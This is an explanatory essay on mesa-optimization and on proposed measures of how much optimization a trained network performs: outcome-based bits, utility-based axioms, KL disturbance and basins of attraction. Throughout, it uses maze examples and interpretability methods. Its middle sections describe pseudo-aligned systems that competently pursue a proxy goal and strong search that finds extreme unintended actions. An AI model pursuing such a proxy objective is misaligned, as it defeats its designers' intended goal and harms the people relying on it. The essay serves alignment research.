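# Measuring how much optimization a trained system performs beyond what its task requires

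## What does it mean for a trained network to optimize?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers called weights. Engineers choose a measure of success and a training algorithm, and the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network scores better. To optimize is to search through possibilities for one that does well by some standard. Training does this by searching through settings of the weights for one that scores well. Whether the trained network also optimizes when it is used is a separate question. It may simply apply what it learned in training, or it may compare options of its own and pick one. A network that compares options may also do more comparing than its task requires. The task baseline is the least optimization that would do the task as well as the network does, and any optimization the network performs beyond that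 is excess optimization.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named the two levels of optimization in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The training algorithm is the base optimizer. A trained model that itself runs an optimization process when it is in use is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). The base optimizer works towards the base objective, the score that the engineers chose. A mesa-optimizer works towards a mesa-objective, a criterion that nobody wrote down but that happened to produce good scores in training. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, not a small agent inside it.

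"Risks from Learned Optimization" counts a system as an optimizer only if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". This definition does not depend on what the system achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching through possible caps.

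### Three ways through a maze

Consider a mouse in a maze on a five-by-five grid, with cheese in the top-right corner. The maze has no loops, so only one route leads from any square to the cheese without doubling back. Any two systems that never waste a step must therefore make the same moves. Suppose training used a thousand such mazes, and three systems solve all of them perfectly.

One is a lookup table that stores the right move for every square of every training maze, 24,000 entries in all. There are 557,568,000 five-by-five mazes without loops, so a table covering all of them would need about 13.4 billion entries. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes the general point that, given enough entries, a table takes a longer program than a procedure that computes the answers, and that the table keeps growing even with the most efficient encoding.

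Another system uses heuristics, learned rules that map situations to answers without comparing options. Its rules might include "go up or right where the walls allow" and "skip openings that lead to dead ends". Training has adjusted these and a few dozen other rules until together they give the correct move everywhere in the thousand mazes.

The remaining system searches. It generates several routes from the mouse's square, evaluates each against a criterion such as "ends at the cheese", and selects the one that passes. Search here means doing all three. Look-ahead is a weaker condition that requires only using a representation of future steps to choose the present one, even if the network considers just one sequence of steps. A network that produced the correct route in one go, and then read the first step off it, would be looking ahead without comparing any routes.

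In the training mazes, the cheese disappears equally fast and the moves are identical in all three cases, so neither a measure of how good the outcome is nor a measure based on the moves can distinguish them. The cases differ only in what happens inside the network, and even the amount of internal work can vary without changing the behaviour. A network that searches for the route once and remembers it behaves exactly like one that repeats the whole search at every step. We therefore need separate measures of how good or unlikely the outcome is, how strongly the behaviour indicates a goal, and how much search runs inside the network.

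The goal inferred from a system's behaviour may not be its inner goal. Hubinger and colleagues call the goal that a system's behaviour appears to serve its "behavioral objective", and define it as what an ideal method for inferring goals from actions would recover. Every object has one, though a bottle cap's may be nothing more than behaving like a bottle cap. They expect a real optimizer to have a more informative behavioral objective, but acknowledge that this assumes search brings enough structure to produce a coherent one.

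The maze also shows that "excess" depends on what one measures. The table compares no routes while the mouse is moving, so the baseline for route comparisons is zero and all of the searcher's comparisons are excess. If we measure program length instead, the table may be the one with the excess, because it may be longer than the search program.

### When the cheese moves

The thousand mazes don't determine which criterion the searcher uses to choose a path. "Ends at the cheese" and "ends in the top-right corner" earn the same score throughout training because the cheese is always in that corner. If someone moves the cheese, the two criteria select different paths.

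| System | Cheese in the corner, training maze | Cheese elsewhere | Cheese elsewhere, unfamiliar walls | Routes compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lookup table | reaches the cheese | has no entry | has no entry | none |
| Heuristics | reaches the cheese | heads for the corner | heads for the corner, may get stuck | none |
| Searcher for cheese | reaches the cheese | reaches the cheese | reaches the cheese | several |
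| Searcher for the corner | reaches the cheese | reaches the corner | reaches the corner | several |

Hubinger and colleagues call the searcher for the corner pseudo-aligned because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not reliably beyond them. Its capabilities carry over to the new maze, but the intended goal does not. It works out its moves afresh from its criterion, so it goes competently to the wrong place. The rules of thumb also lead to the wrong place, but they work badly among walls they were not tuned for, which limits how far the mistake goes.

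A trained agent can pursue something that merely coincided with the intended goal during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which uses a cheese-in-the-corner maze, credits Hubinger with proposing in 2019 a navigation task in which location stands in for the real goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the experiment. An agent trained with the cheese always in the upper right corner went to that corner and ignored the cheese when it was placed at random. When training scattered the cheese over a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location until the region was quite large. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, not counting cases where the path to the gem crossed the red line.

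These behavioural results show agents heading steadily for something other than the intended target, but they do not show that the agents search. A mouse with a simple tendency to move up and right would reach the same corner without searching.

The amount of search a system does matters separately from whether it has the right criterion. Hubinger and colleagues list unintended optimization as a safety problem of its own, because a powerful search may find extreme actions outside the scope the designers intended. If two systems share a slightly wrong criterion, and one compares three options while the other compares a million, the second is much more likely to find an option that satisfies the criterion in a way nobody saw during training. A system trained on a simple task may still do a lot of search. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained on one long maze. A list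 of turns would solve it, but a general procedure for solving mazes can have a shorter description, so a training process that favours short descriptions might produce the general solver. Both would solve that maze, so the network's score on it wouldn't show which one it had learned.

### What would count as finding search?

Hubinger and colleagues conceded in 2019 that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, and that this made it hard to say whether a given model was one. Researchers have since disagreed partly about what networks do and partly about what the word means.

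Some researchers expect search to be an identifiable procedure. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as a process that takes in a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The post argues that sceptics are picturing the wrong algorithm, one that generates complete plans and discards the bad ones. Efficient search works on constraints and subproblems, and it can generate its own heuristics by ignoring some of the constraints. If it ignores the walls of a maze, for instance, the shortest route is a straight line, and it can use the length of that line to decide which openings to try first. Since the subproblems are themselves search problems, a compact system would benefit from reusing one procedure that accepts any goal as an input. Such a procedure should be findable, and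 johnswentworth's earlier post, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), proposed finding it and replacing its goal with one that people have chosen.

A commenter on that earlier post objected that search takes much more compute than heuristics. A model limited to 10^15 operations cannot consider 10^100 plans. It might consider ten, or a million, but then most of the optimization happens in choosing which plans to consider. *Searching for Search* (2022) counts settling on one of 2^N candidates as N bits of optimization. By that measure, picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 bits. Picking the best of a million accounts for about 20 of them, and the process that proposed the million accounts for the other 312. A network could thus satisfy the strict definition of search while heuristics did more than nine tenths of the narrowing. The reply was that good heuristics are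 part of search and that general methods exist for producing them. The commenter came to accept this as a plausible architecture, but still expected real systems to be closely tuned to their training domains, with search in a minor role.

Others think that whatever search there is will be spread through the network and mixed with heuristics, mainly because of the network's architecture. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers, and no layer can pass information back to itself. *Searching for Search* points out that if a search needs to evaluate five positions one after another, the network must learn the evaluating routine separately in five places. Search then loses much of the compactness that was supposed to favour it. Ivan Vendrov, replying to johnswentworth, found the case for self-generated heuristics persuasive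 but thought the argument from recursion held only for recurrent networks, which can run the same layers repeatedly.

*llms as giant lookup tables of shallow circuits* (2026) offers a recent version of this view, describing language models as vast collections of small circuits of limited depth that are capable without looking much like optimizers. The post leaves open a large difficulty, which is that a model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back gets many more serial steps than a single pass allows. Commenters added that later positions in a text can also draw directly on internal states from earlier ones. The shortage of serial steps is therefore a good argument about one pass through a network, but a much weaker one about a model that reasons at length.

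The most discouraging position is that the concept of search is too loose to look for. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) tries to define search broadly enough to include generating random options and keeping the best, gradient descent (which repeatedly modifies a single option), and binary search (which starts with every option and discards half at each step). The resulting definition covers all three, but the post's author calls it useless for finding anything. The boundary between search and heuristics is also unclear, since a thermostat can be described as searching over the options "up" and "down". The post suggests looking for substeps such as generating, evaluating, comparing and selecting, which have tighter definitions, but by the time of publication its author had come to doubt that looking for search was worthwhile.

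If a network has a distinct search procedure, one can in principle count the options it evaluates and compare the count with a baseline. The count becomes dependent on where the observer draws the line if search blends into heuristics. Measuring how much of each substep the network performs would then be more informative than a yes-or-no answer. The narrow definition, which requires several options, a criterion and a selection, will miss some processes that deserve to be called optimization, but it describes something that an experiment could fail to find.

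### The basic tools for looking inside

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. In the maze, it turns a picture of the board into one move. Each layer produces intermediate numbers, called activations, which researchers examine.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read specific information from the activations, such as the mouse's square three moves from now. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a successful probe shows that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The information may be left over from earlier processing, and later layers may never use it. The probe may also be reading something correlated with the target. *Searching for Search* gives the example of probes that read "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero but might be picking up the number of pieces on the board. A powerful probe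 may also work out the answer by itself. In the maze, the future route follows from the picture, so a strong enough probe could solve the maze from activations that encode only the walls. One check is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy there from its accuracy on the real ones. If the difference is small, the probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses particular activations to compute its output. The experimenter replaces some activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then checks whether the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). Suppose two mazes call for different first moves because their routes diverge three squares on. If copying the activations that seem to encode the third square from one run into the other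 changes the first move, the network's choice depends on those activations.

Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what that part contributed. A more selective form removes only the direction in the activations from which a probe reads its answer. A drop in performance is evidence that the network was using the information, provided that the removal did not damage anything else. If performance holds up, the network may still have been using the information, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, it may hold a second copy or have another way of reaching the same answer. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) found this kind of redundancy in a maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters, which represented its goal in several places at once.

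A computation that passes the causal tests may still not determine the output. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes a chess network in which competing heuristics can override a computed solution even when it is present and active. Negative results are even weaker evidence. If a probe finds no candidate moves, that rules out only candidate moves in a form the probe can read. The network might be comparing threats, stretches of a route, or something that has no name in chess or maze solving.

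## Can optimization be measured by how good the outcome is?

The oldest proposed measure of optimization uses only outcomes, which are easier to observe than activations. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky started from the idea that an optimizer steers the world towards states that rank high in its preferences. The higher the outcome ranks, the fewer states are at least as good, and the less likely it is that one of them would have come about without the optimizer. He defined optimization power as this improbability, measured in bits.

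### Counting in bits

Take eight outcomes that are equally likely by default, ranked from worst to best, and a system that brings about the second best. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the default probability of doing so well is 2/8, or 1/4. The measure is minus the base-2 logarithm of this probability:

optimization power of outcome x = −log2 (default probability of an outcome at least as good as x)

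The second best of eight outcomes, with a default probability of 1/4, scores 2 bits. The best scores 3 bits, the fourth best 1 bit and the worst 0, since every outcome is at least as good as the worst. Each additional bit halves the chance of doing at least as well by default, and a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9 bits. Because the measure is logarithmic, bits from independent successes add. Getting at least the second best of eight outcomes in each of two independent problems has a default probability of 1/16, which is 4 bits.

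When an action's result is uncertain, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, average the scores of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An action with an even chance of producing the best or the fourth best of the eight outcomes scores (3 + 1)/2 = 2 bits, the same as an action certain to produce the second best. A system that does nothing, and so leaves all eight outcomes equally likely, still scores about 1.09 bits, because good outcomes raise the average and no outcome has a negative score to offset them.

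The calculation also needs the system's goal as an input. Any run of 30 coin flips is the best possible result for someone who wanted exactly that run, and would score 30 bits. Yudkowsky therefore requires that describing the goal, and how well the system pursues it, shorten the total description of what happens. An arbitrary run of 30 flips takes 30 bits to specify, whether as an outcome or as a goal, so assuming the goal saves nothing. Assuming a goal doesn't help describe a coin that always lands heads either, because "it always lands heads" predicts the flips just as well.

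Even when the goal is known, a high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. A commenter under *Measuring Optimization Power* compared the measure to a p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme by chance. A p-value doesn't account for how likely the result is under the rival hypothesis. Suppose any optimizer that might be present would score at least 100 bits. A score of 10 bits would then be evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce a score that high only once in 1,024 tries.

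### The world without the system

The score also depends on the default distribution, which we have so far taken as given. In the maze example, the mouse's route to the cheese might pass four junctions with two ways onward at each. If the default is a mouse that chooses at random and never turns back, it finds the cheese one time in 16, so the successful mouse scores 4 bits. If the default is a mouse that sits still, it has no chance of reaching the cheese, so the score is infinite. If the default is a forecast by someone who knows that this mouse is good at mazes, the probability of success is close to 1, so the score is close to 0.

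So the default has to exclude the ability being measured but keep the walls, the cheese and the mouse's legs. That requires knowing in advance which part of the world is the optimizer, which is easy for a mouse. Altair (2012), in *mathematical measures of optimization power*, found it much harder for evolution or a forest fire, and asked what "in the absence of" an optimizer would mean. The optimizer's matter might be gone, it might be present but inactive, or it might never have existed, and these are different worlds with different probabilities.

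One commenter suggested using random noise in place of the system's output as the default. For an AI that acts on the world only through a one-gigabit network connection, this default would treat every possible second of traffic, all 2^(10^9) signals, as equally likely. This separates skill from physical means, so a paralysed person does not score as a weaker optimizer merely because no brain signal would raise an arm. Altair replied that noise is not neutral. A car with random controls lurches about and hits things, while a car with no driver stands still. Compared with the lurching car, a driver who never leaves the parking space would look rather skilled. Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, proposes comparing systems with a fixed reference agent, possibly one that always takes a "null action". That makes scores comparable within one study, but somebody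 still has to choose the agent.

A further objection, raised in response to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, is that a system seems to stop optimizing once an observer understands it. The better one understands its inner workings, the less surprising its results are, so someone who writes an optimization algorithm and knows what result it will reach would have to conclude that it isn't optimizing. One of the post's authors replied with the example of a room-tidying robot. The observer thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Studying the robot's code doesn't change the score, because the score depends only on how likely the observer thinks a tidy room would be without the robot. If the observer put that chance at 1 in 1,048,576, the same robot would score 20 bits.

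The critics objected that someone who knew everything would see only one way for the world to go, so the untidy room would be imaginary. The fallback was to replace the imagined world with a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room once with the robot and once without. This answers the objection well for a trained network, because researchers can remove it from its environment and put it back as often as they like, though they still have to decide what, if anything, acts in its place.

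Yudkowsky later accepts that the observer matters. *Optimization* (2026), his reference article on the forum LessWrong, treats optimization as a viewpoint worth taking when the result is easier to predict than the steps. Few people can predict the next move of Stockfish, a very strong chess program, but anyone can predict that it will win. Predicting where a ball will stop on a rugged mountainside, by contrast, requires following the slope until the ball gets stuck in a pit, and assuming that it "wants" to reach the bottom gives the wrong answer. On this account, Stockfish is more of an optimizer than the ball, even though its code could be known in finer detail than the ball's path. The account explains why people find the concept useful, but it is less useful for finding a number that two observers with different knowledge would agree on.

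### Easy results with high scores

A commenter under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. The buttons are equally easy to press, but if the default is a random draw from all possible worlds, pressing the first scores far more bits. If the default is instead a random press of one of the two buttons, the gap shrinks to 1 bit, with the best world scoring 1 and the taco 0. But the commenter argued that finding the right default is then nearly the whole problem.

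The size of the outcome space has a similar effect. Someone who opens a four-digit lock by reading the code off a note scores 13.3 bits for hitting one possibility in 10,000. With an eight-digit lock, the score doubles to 26.6 bits, although the person has only read four more digits.

Problems of very different difficulty can get the same score. A comment on Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) compares two puzzles. The first gives two numbers, x and z, and asks for a y that makes x + y equal z. The second gives a logical formula and asks for an assignment of true and false to its variables that makes the formula true. A pocket calculator can solve the first, but no known method solves the second efficiently in general. Yet both can be set up so that a random guess succeeds, say, once in 2^20 tries, and then each solution scores 20 bits.

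Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in the 2008 post, where he separated optimization power from what impresses people, which depends on how hard a problem is for a human mind. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a new problem to optimize in each game, while its programmers could count every win as part of the one large effort they had already made. According to a reply under the post to a question about rugged and smooth landscapes, the measure deliberately leaves out the structure of the search space, because a problem that is easy for one mind can be too hard for another.

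The measure also leaves out how much computation a system uses. A critic in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* objected that exhaustive search would get the highest score. Armstrong replied that the measure applies to a whole system, including its hardware and deadline, so an AI that someone will destroy in a year unless it produces something gains nothing from a search that takes ten years. This makes the measure well defined, but a slow method and a fast one still score the same if both reach the same result by the deadline. *What is optimization power, formally?* (sbenthall, 2014) found it odd that a discussion so concerned with speed and computing capacity made no use of computational complexity theory.

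The lookup table, the heuristics and the searcher from the maze therefore all score 4 bits on the route with four junctions.

### From rankings to amounts

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes and ignores how much better one is than another. Armstrong pointed out that a solution might be ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only very slightly better, and that an AI that found it would be nothing to fear. A commenter attributed this to the problem being solved. If half of all solutions already achieve 99% of the possible value, one bit of optimization is enough to get nearly all of it, and another hundred bits can add very little.

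A ranking leaves out how much better one outcome is than another, and this omission matters more under uncertainty. We can't tell from a ranking alone whether an even chance of the best and the third-best outcome is better than the second-best for certain. We also need a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, changes no preference between gambles, so it should not change how much optimization has taken place.

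Altair's 2012 post tries to define optimization power as a rate that is positive when expected utility rises and negative when it falls. Altair also wanted constant optimization power to produce exponential growth, because a system that improves its position can use the gains to improve it further. A constant rate of change produces only linear growth, so Altair's tentative formula divides the rate by the absolute value of expected utility. If expected utility is 10 and rises by 1 a day, the score is 0.1 per day. Adding 90 to every utility lowers the score to 0.01, although nothing about the world or anyone's preferences has changed. The formula is also undefined when expected utility is zero.

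Altair tried to defend a natural zero for utility, the point at which an optimizer has no resources and so can do nothing. This would imply that no functioning optimizer has negative expected utility, and that the standard theory of utility is incomplete. One commenter preferred the plain rate and saw no reason why steady power should produce exponential growth. Another suggested dividing by the spread of expected utilities across the system's available options, so that shifting or rescaling the utilities would not change the result.

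MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried another repair. They took the share of the default expected utility, measured from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score is minus the logarithm of that share. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total and scores 0.81 bits, and the middle one scores 0. But the score also depends on outcomes that cannot occur, which it should not. Adding a fourth outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero changes the scores to 1.58 and 0.58 bits. As the impossible outcome gets worse, the differences in utility between the real ones stop mattering and the score approaches Yudkowsky's. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* incorrectly describes the flaw as letting one push the score arbitrarily low.

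The post also examines johnswentworth's equivalence between maximizing utility and shortening descriptions, and finds that multiplying the utility function by a constant multiplies the number of bits by the same constant.

### Six requirements and what they force

Later in 2023, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stopped trying formulas one at a time and wrote down what a good one should do. The measure takes a default distribution, the distribution that an action produces, and a utility function, and returns a number. They asked for six properties:

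- Continuity: small changes in the probabilities or utilities produce small changes in the score.
- Invariance under rescaling: multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Invariance under shifting: so does adding the same number to every utility.
- Zero for no change: an action that leaves expected utility where the default had it scores zero.
- Strict monotonicity: of two actions, the one with higher expected utility scores more.
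- Convex-linearity: if a coin flip decides between two actions, the score is the average of their scores, and likewise for other odds.

They added, informally, that the measure should be interesting and not weird. They hoped to do for optimization what Claude Shannon did for information. Shannon's entropy is the average of the information in single events, and convex-linearity requires a similar structure for optimization, in which each outcome has an amount of optimization and an action's amount is the average over its outcomes.

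Their result is that any measure with all six properties is the expectation of a shifted and rescaled utility function. The proof is short. By convex-linearity, an action's score is the average of numbers attached to single outcomes. Call these numbers v. For a given default and utility function u, v is itself a utility function, and by strict monotonicity it ranks all gambles in the same order as u. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that two utility functions which agree on all gambles differ only by a shift and a positive rescaling, so v = a·u + b, with a above zero. The default must score zero, which fixes b. What remains is

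score = a × (expected utility under the action − expected utility by default)

The factor a may depend on the default and on u, but not on the action, and it must shrink as u is scaled up so that their product stays the same. A commenter on the earlier post had suggested measuring improvement in standard deviations of utility under the default. That measure has exactly this form, except that it is undefined when the default leaves no spread. It is a sensible number to report, but for a single goal and a single default it ranks actions in the same order as expected utility, with proportional gaps between them. It therefore measures how good the result was in different units. The authors acknowledged that some cleverly chosen a might still prove interesting, but called the theorem moderately strong evidence against it.

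Yudkowsky's measure avoids the problem by failing three of the six conditions. It doesn't change when utilities are shifted or rescaled, and it averages, but it is not continuous. With utilities of 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome scores 1.58 bits. Raising the middle utility to 3.999 leaves that score unchanged, but raising it to 4 lowers the score to 0.58 bits because two outcomes are then equally good.

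Monotonicity fails for the same three outcomes, which are equally likely by default. An action that always produces the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3. Two of the three outcomes are at least that good, so it scores log2(3/2), about 0.58 bits. An even chance of the worst and the best has an expected utility of only 2, but scores half of log2(3), about 0.79 bits. Doing nothing leaves the default in place, with an expected utility of 2.33 and an average score of 0.72 bits. Yudkowsky's measure therefore ranks the three options in the reverse order of their expected utility, with the harmful gamble first, inaction second and the one helpful action last.

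Whether this counts against the measure depends on what optimization is supposed to be. Altair, who had moved away from the 2012 approach, argued in the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* that optimization is only movement up an ordering. On this view, utility functions belong to agents, which need them to choose between gambles. Natural selection and gradient descent, the usual method for training networks, never make such choices. Bagiński replies in effect that an ordering is not enough, because nearly every environment of interest is uncertain and comparing optimizers there requires numbers. Yudkowsky gets numbers by converting ranks to bits, but adding up those bits over time and preferring the agent with the highest expected total is ordinary reward maximization, with the bits as the reward.

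Strict monotonicity itself is also open to doubt. Suppose the goal is altitude, and a tourist takes a cable car to 3,000 metres while a climber gets up a sheer face to 2,500. Under this requirement, the tourist has optimized more because the tourist got higher. That is right if the measure should track how desirable the result is, but plainly wrong if it should track how hard the result was to bring about.

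### The least disturbance that would have done

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, suggested giving up convex-linearity. He starts with disturbance, a measure of how much an action changes the world, defined independently of any goal. The optimization in an action is then the smallest disturbance of the default that would have achieved a result at least as good.

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel measure disturbance by KL divergence. For a default distribution p and another distribution q, this is the sum over outcomes of p × log2(p/q). It is zero if the two are identical and grows as q takes probability away from outcomes that are likely under p. The score for an action that improves on the default is the smallest divergence from the default among all distributions with at least the action's expected utility.

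The action that always gives the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3, so that is the target. The distribution closest to the default that reaches it keeps the middle outcome at 1/3, lowers the worst to 1/6 and raises the best to 1/2. Its divergence from the default is about 0.14 bits, which is the action's score. The action's own divergence is infinite because it rules out two outcomes that the default allowed. On Garrabrant's view, everything beyond the 0.14 bits is wasted motion, because it changed the world without raising expected utility more than a smaller change would have. An example would be a tidying robot that also reshelves all the books.

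An action that lowers expected utility gets a negative score, equal in size to the least disturbance that would bring its distribution back to something as good as the default. The three cases now come out in the right order:

| What happens | Expected utility | Yudkowsky's score (bits) | Improvement (standard deviations) | Garrabrant's score (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
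| Default, each outcome one time in three | 2.33 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| Even chance of worst and best | 2 | 0.79 | −0.20 | −0.02 |

The drawback is that the score for choosing randomly between two actions is no longer the average of their scores. Suppose a room is as likely as not to be tidy by default. Leaving it alone scores 0, and an action that raises the chance of tidiness to 3/4 scores 0.21 bits. Choosing between the two by coin flip gives a 5/8 chance of tidiness, which scores 0.05 bits, while the average of the two scores is about 0.10. The proposal therefore offers something like Shannon's entropy, but without the amounts of information in single events that entropy averages. This matters little to people who don't value the analogy with Shannon's theory.

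Under KL divergence, an action that guarantees the best outcome scores infinity, because no distribution closer to the default is as good and this one gives every other outcome zero probability. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from the action's distribution to the default, gives log2(3), or 1.58 bits, which is also Yudkowsky's score for the best of three outcomes. The paper notes that other measures of disturbance would also work. All of them need a default distribution, so the problem of what to leave out of it remains.

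Unlike the other proposals, Garrabrant's compares what a system did with the smallest change that would have been as good. This comparison has the form of an excess over a baseline, but it covers only effects on the world, so a system that deliberates for an hour before making that smallest change has no wasted motion.

### Optimization strength as a dial

In more recent work, researchers mostly set the strength of optimization and then study its effects. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, consider a proxy equal to the true goal plus an error, and select the top fraction α of options by the proxy. They plot the true goal against log2(1/α), which is Yudkowsky's score for an option at the cut-off when options are ranked by the proxy. When the goal is bounded and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the true goal rises with the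 first bits and then levels off. When large errors are common enough, further selection on the proxy can lower the true goal.

The number of bits of optimization that is safe depends heavily on how the proxy's errors are distributed. For errors with thick tails, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, one should select no more tightly than the top 49%, or about 1 bit. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, or 2.8 bits, and selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors follow a normal distribution, their formula gives a limit of roughly 35 bits at a correlation of 0.99. We therefore can't infer much from a score in bits about how good an outcome is for people unless we also know how the system's ranking differs from theirs.

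*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses a parameter for "optimization pressure" that limits how far a distribution over policies may move from a uniform starting distribution. No matter how few bits people use to describe what they want, some proxy improves on present performance if this limit is tight enough.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, define an optimizer as a function that takes a default distribution over outcomes, a value function and a power k, and returns a new distribution. At k = 0, the new distribution is the same as the default. As k grows, the expected value never falls, and in the limit it approaches the highest value available while probability concentrates on outcomes with values near that maximum. Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each outcome's default probability by e^(k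 × value) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

They illustrate the danger with a railway junction that has four possible switch settings, one of which makes two trains collide. People value the crash at 0 and the other three settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. An agent agrees about those three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings are equally likely at the start, a Boltzmann optimizer with the agent's values raises the chance of a crash from 25% to 31% at k = 1 and to 70% at k = 10.

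Values of k can't be compared across systems. The definition also allows an optimizer that chooses the top-valued outcome whenever k is above zero, and for that optimizer a crash is already certain at k = 1. Even for the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplying the agent's values by ten has the same effect as raising k from 1 to 10, although it doesn't change the agent's preferences.

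## Can it be measured by how far outcomes are narrowed, with no goal named?

Every measure in the previous section needs a ranking of outcomes, and we may not know the right ranking for a trained network. An alternative that doesn't require knowing the goal is to check whether many different starting points lead to the same few results. In the maze, a competent system always brings the mouse to the corner, whichever of the 25 squares it starts on. If all 25 starting squares are equally likely, ending on a single square is a narrowing of log2(25), or about 4.6 bits.

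### Wide basins and small targets

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any state in a large set, its basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, even if something disturbs it on the way. The definition covers the whole physical system, which for a house under construction includes the builders, the timber and the site. If someone knocks down a wall overnight, the builders put it back and the system continues toward a finished house.

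Flint's example from computing is a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while it runs, the program still reaches the same answer. Overwriting it with −3 leads to the negative root instead, because −3 lies outside the basin. Billiard balls fail the test because moving one changes where they all come to rest. A satellite fails because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A capped bottle fails because a water molecule outside it has no tendency to go back in.

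Flint suggests three quantities. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance the system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that does the optimizing and a part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a tiny change to the system would make it reach a different target just as reliably. No formula combines these into a single number.

A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley is an optimizing system. It reaches the bottom from anywhere on the slopes, even after a kick, but a barrier across the slope stops it, and no tiny change to the ball or the valley would make it settle somewhere else. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust. Flint therefore treats optimization as a matter of degree and places the ball near the weak end.

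A thermostat set to 25 degrees also qualifies. The room can start much colder or hotter, and it returns to 25 degrees after someone opens a window. The system divides clearly into thermostat and room, and turning a dial gives it a new target. Retargetability looks like the most promising of the three for finding an explicit goal, because changing one criterion in the maze searcher redirects all its routes, while redirecting the lookup table means rewriting moves throughout. But the thermostat is as easy to redirect as the searcher, even though it compares no options.

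Some researchers accept the ball as an optimizer. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page from the research group Dovetail, counts simple attractors as optimizers, though boring ones, and treats agents as the more interesting class. It also states that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimizing system.

The definition also excludes some computations that seem to count as optimization, which is a more awkward problem for the study of networks. A program can find the minimum of a function by solving an equation once, without improving an estimate step by step. If one of its intermediate values is overwritten, the program doesn't recover and its answer is wrong. Flint says that a network that identifies faces in a single forward pass is not an optimizing system either. A network that compared several routes within one pass could therefore fail a test that a rolling ball passes.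 The network, the mouse and the maze would pass if treated as one system over many moves.

The amount of narrowing also depends on which states the observer counts. A program that sets 1,000 bits of memory to zero turns 2^1000 possible states into one. This trivial operation achieves 1,000 bits of narrowing, more than 200 times as much as the mouse does. The observer also has to choose which part of the world to measure, because the laws of physics don't allow everything to narrow at once. *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization* points out that optimization can reduce entropy, the spread of possible states, only in a subsystem.

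The choice of what to record can reverse a comparison. Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on any of the 25 squares. A mouse that seeks the corner always finishes there, so its position narrows by the full 4.6 bits. A mouse that seeks the cheese is equally likely to finish on any square, so its position doesn't narrow at all. If we instead record the distance between mouse and cheese, the cheese-seeker always finishes at zero while the corner-seeker's distance varies, so deciding what to record reintroduces a goal.

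### Climbing an ordering

Altair later viewed optimization as only movement up an ordering, which requires no target set. In *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), the ordering need not reflect anyone's preferences. For space probes that roll into a crater, the ordering ranks lower positions above higher ones.

Each state gets a score like Yudkowsky's, and the optimization over a stretch of time is the final state's score minus the initial state's. For example, rank the states of three fair coins by the number of heads. The probability of at least one head is 7/8, so a state with one head scores 0.19 bits. The probability of three heads is 1/8, so that state scores 3 bits. Turning over the two tails to get three heads is therefore 2.81 bits of optimization, and turning them back is −2.81 bits.

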